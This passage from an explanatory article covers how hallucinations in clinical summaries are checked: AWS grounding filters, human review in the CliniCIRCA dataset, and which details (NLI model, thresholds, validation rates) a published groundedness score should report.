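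Cloud providers sell checks that can withhold whole responses. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a filter that requires a reference source and the user's query, and works for summaries, paraphrases and answers to questions. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, customers can filter for grounding or relevance, set a threshold for each, and either block a failing response or just record the result. AWS advises setting the threshold according to how much inaccuracy the application can tolerate. Blocking whole responses works poorly for long summaries. Bedi and colleagues rejected 28% to 84% of summaries when they used this approach to reach their 15% target, whereas flagging single sentences kept every draft.

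### Why one team left the search to people

*CliniCIRCA* used an LLM judge to check whether timelines were complete, faithful in meaning and correctly dated, but people checked all 15,891 events for unsupported claims. The paper gives three reasons: a reviewer has to establish that a claim has no support anywhere in the note, LLM judges vary in reliability, and a subtle, plausible invention is hard to tell from a real finding. The dataset was also meant to serve as a reference, so any hallucination the judge missed would have been treated as correct.

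The reviewers found seven hallucinations. The checker from the earlier calculation would have caught five or six of them and raised nearly 1,600 false flags, leaving people with a lot to read. Exhaustive review made sense for 52 discharge summaries that others would use as a standard, but few hospitals could do it for every summary.

### What a published score should state

A groundedness score is hard to interpret without the details below. The last column gives them for the 0.90 that Mehenni and Zouaq reported for constrained decoding.

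| Detail | What to state | Mehenni and Zouaq's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the exact NLI model and its training data | DeBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI |
| Premise unit | sentence, retrieved passages, note or whole record | one note |
| Hypothesis form | sentence, atomic fact or labelled value | "[concept] : [extracted value]" |
| Score mapping | how three probabilities become one score | entailment probability |
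| Aggregation | how scores combine, and what has equal weight | average, over either values or notes |
| Threshold | the value, and the data used to choose it | none |
| Human validation | agreement with clinicians on the same kind of text | none |

The validation should report separately the share of supported statements the checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it catches, along with how many statements were unsupported overall. Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in these rates. On one dataset in Godbole and Jia's study, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while a smaller checker with the same balanced accuracy had nearly the opposite rates. In a note where almost every sentence is supported, GPT-4 Turbo would wrongly flag about a third of the text and the smaller checker nearly half.
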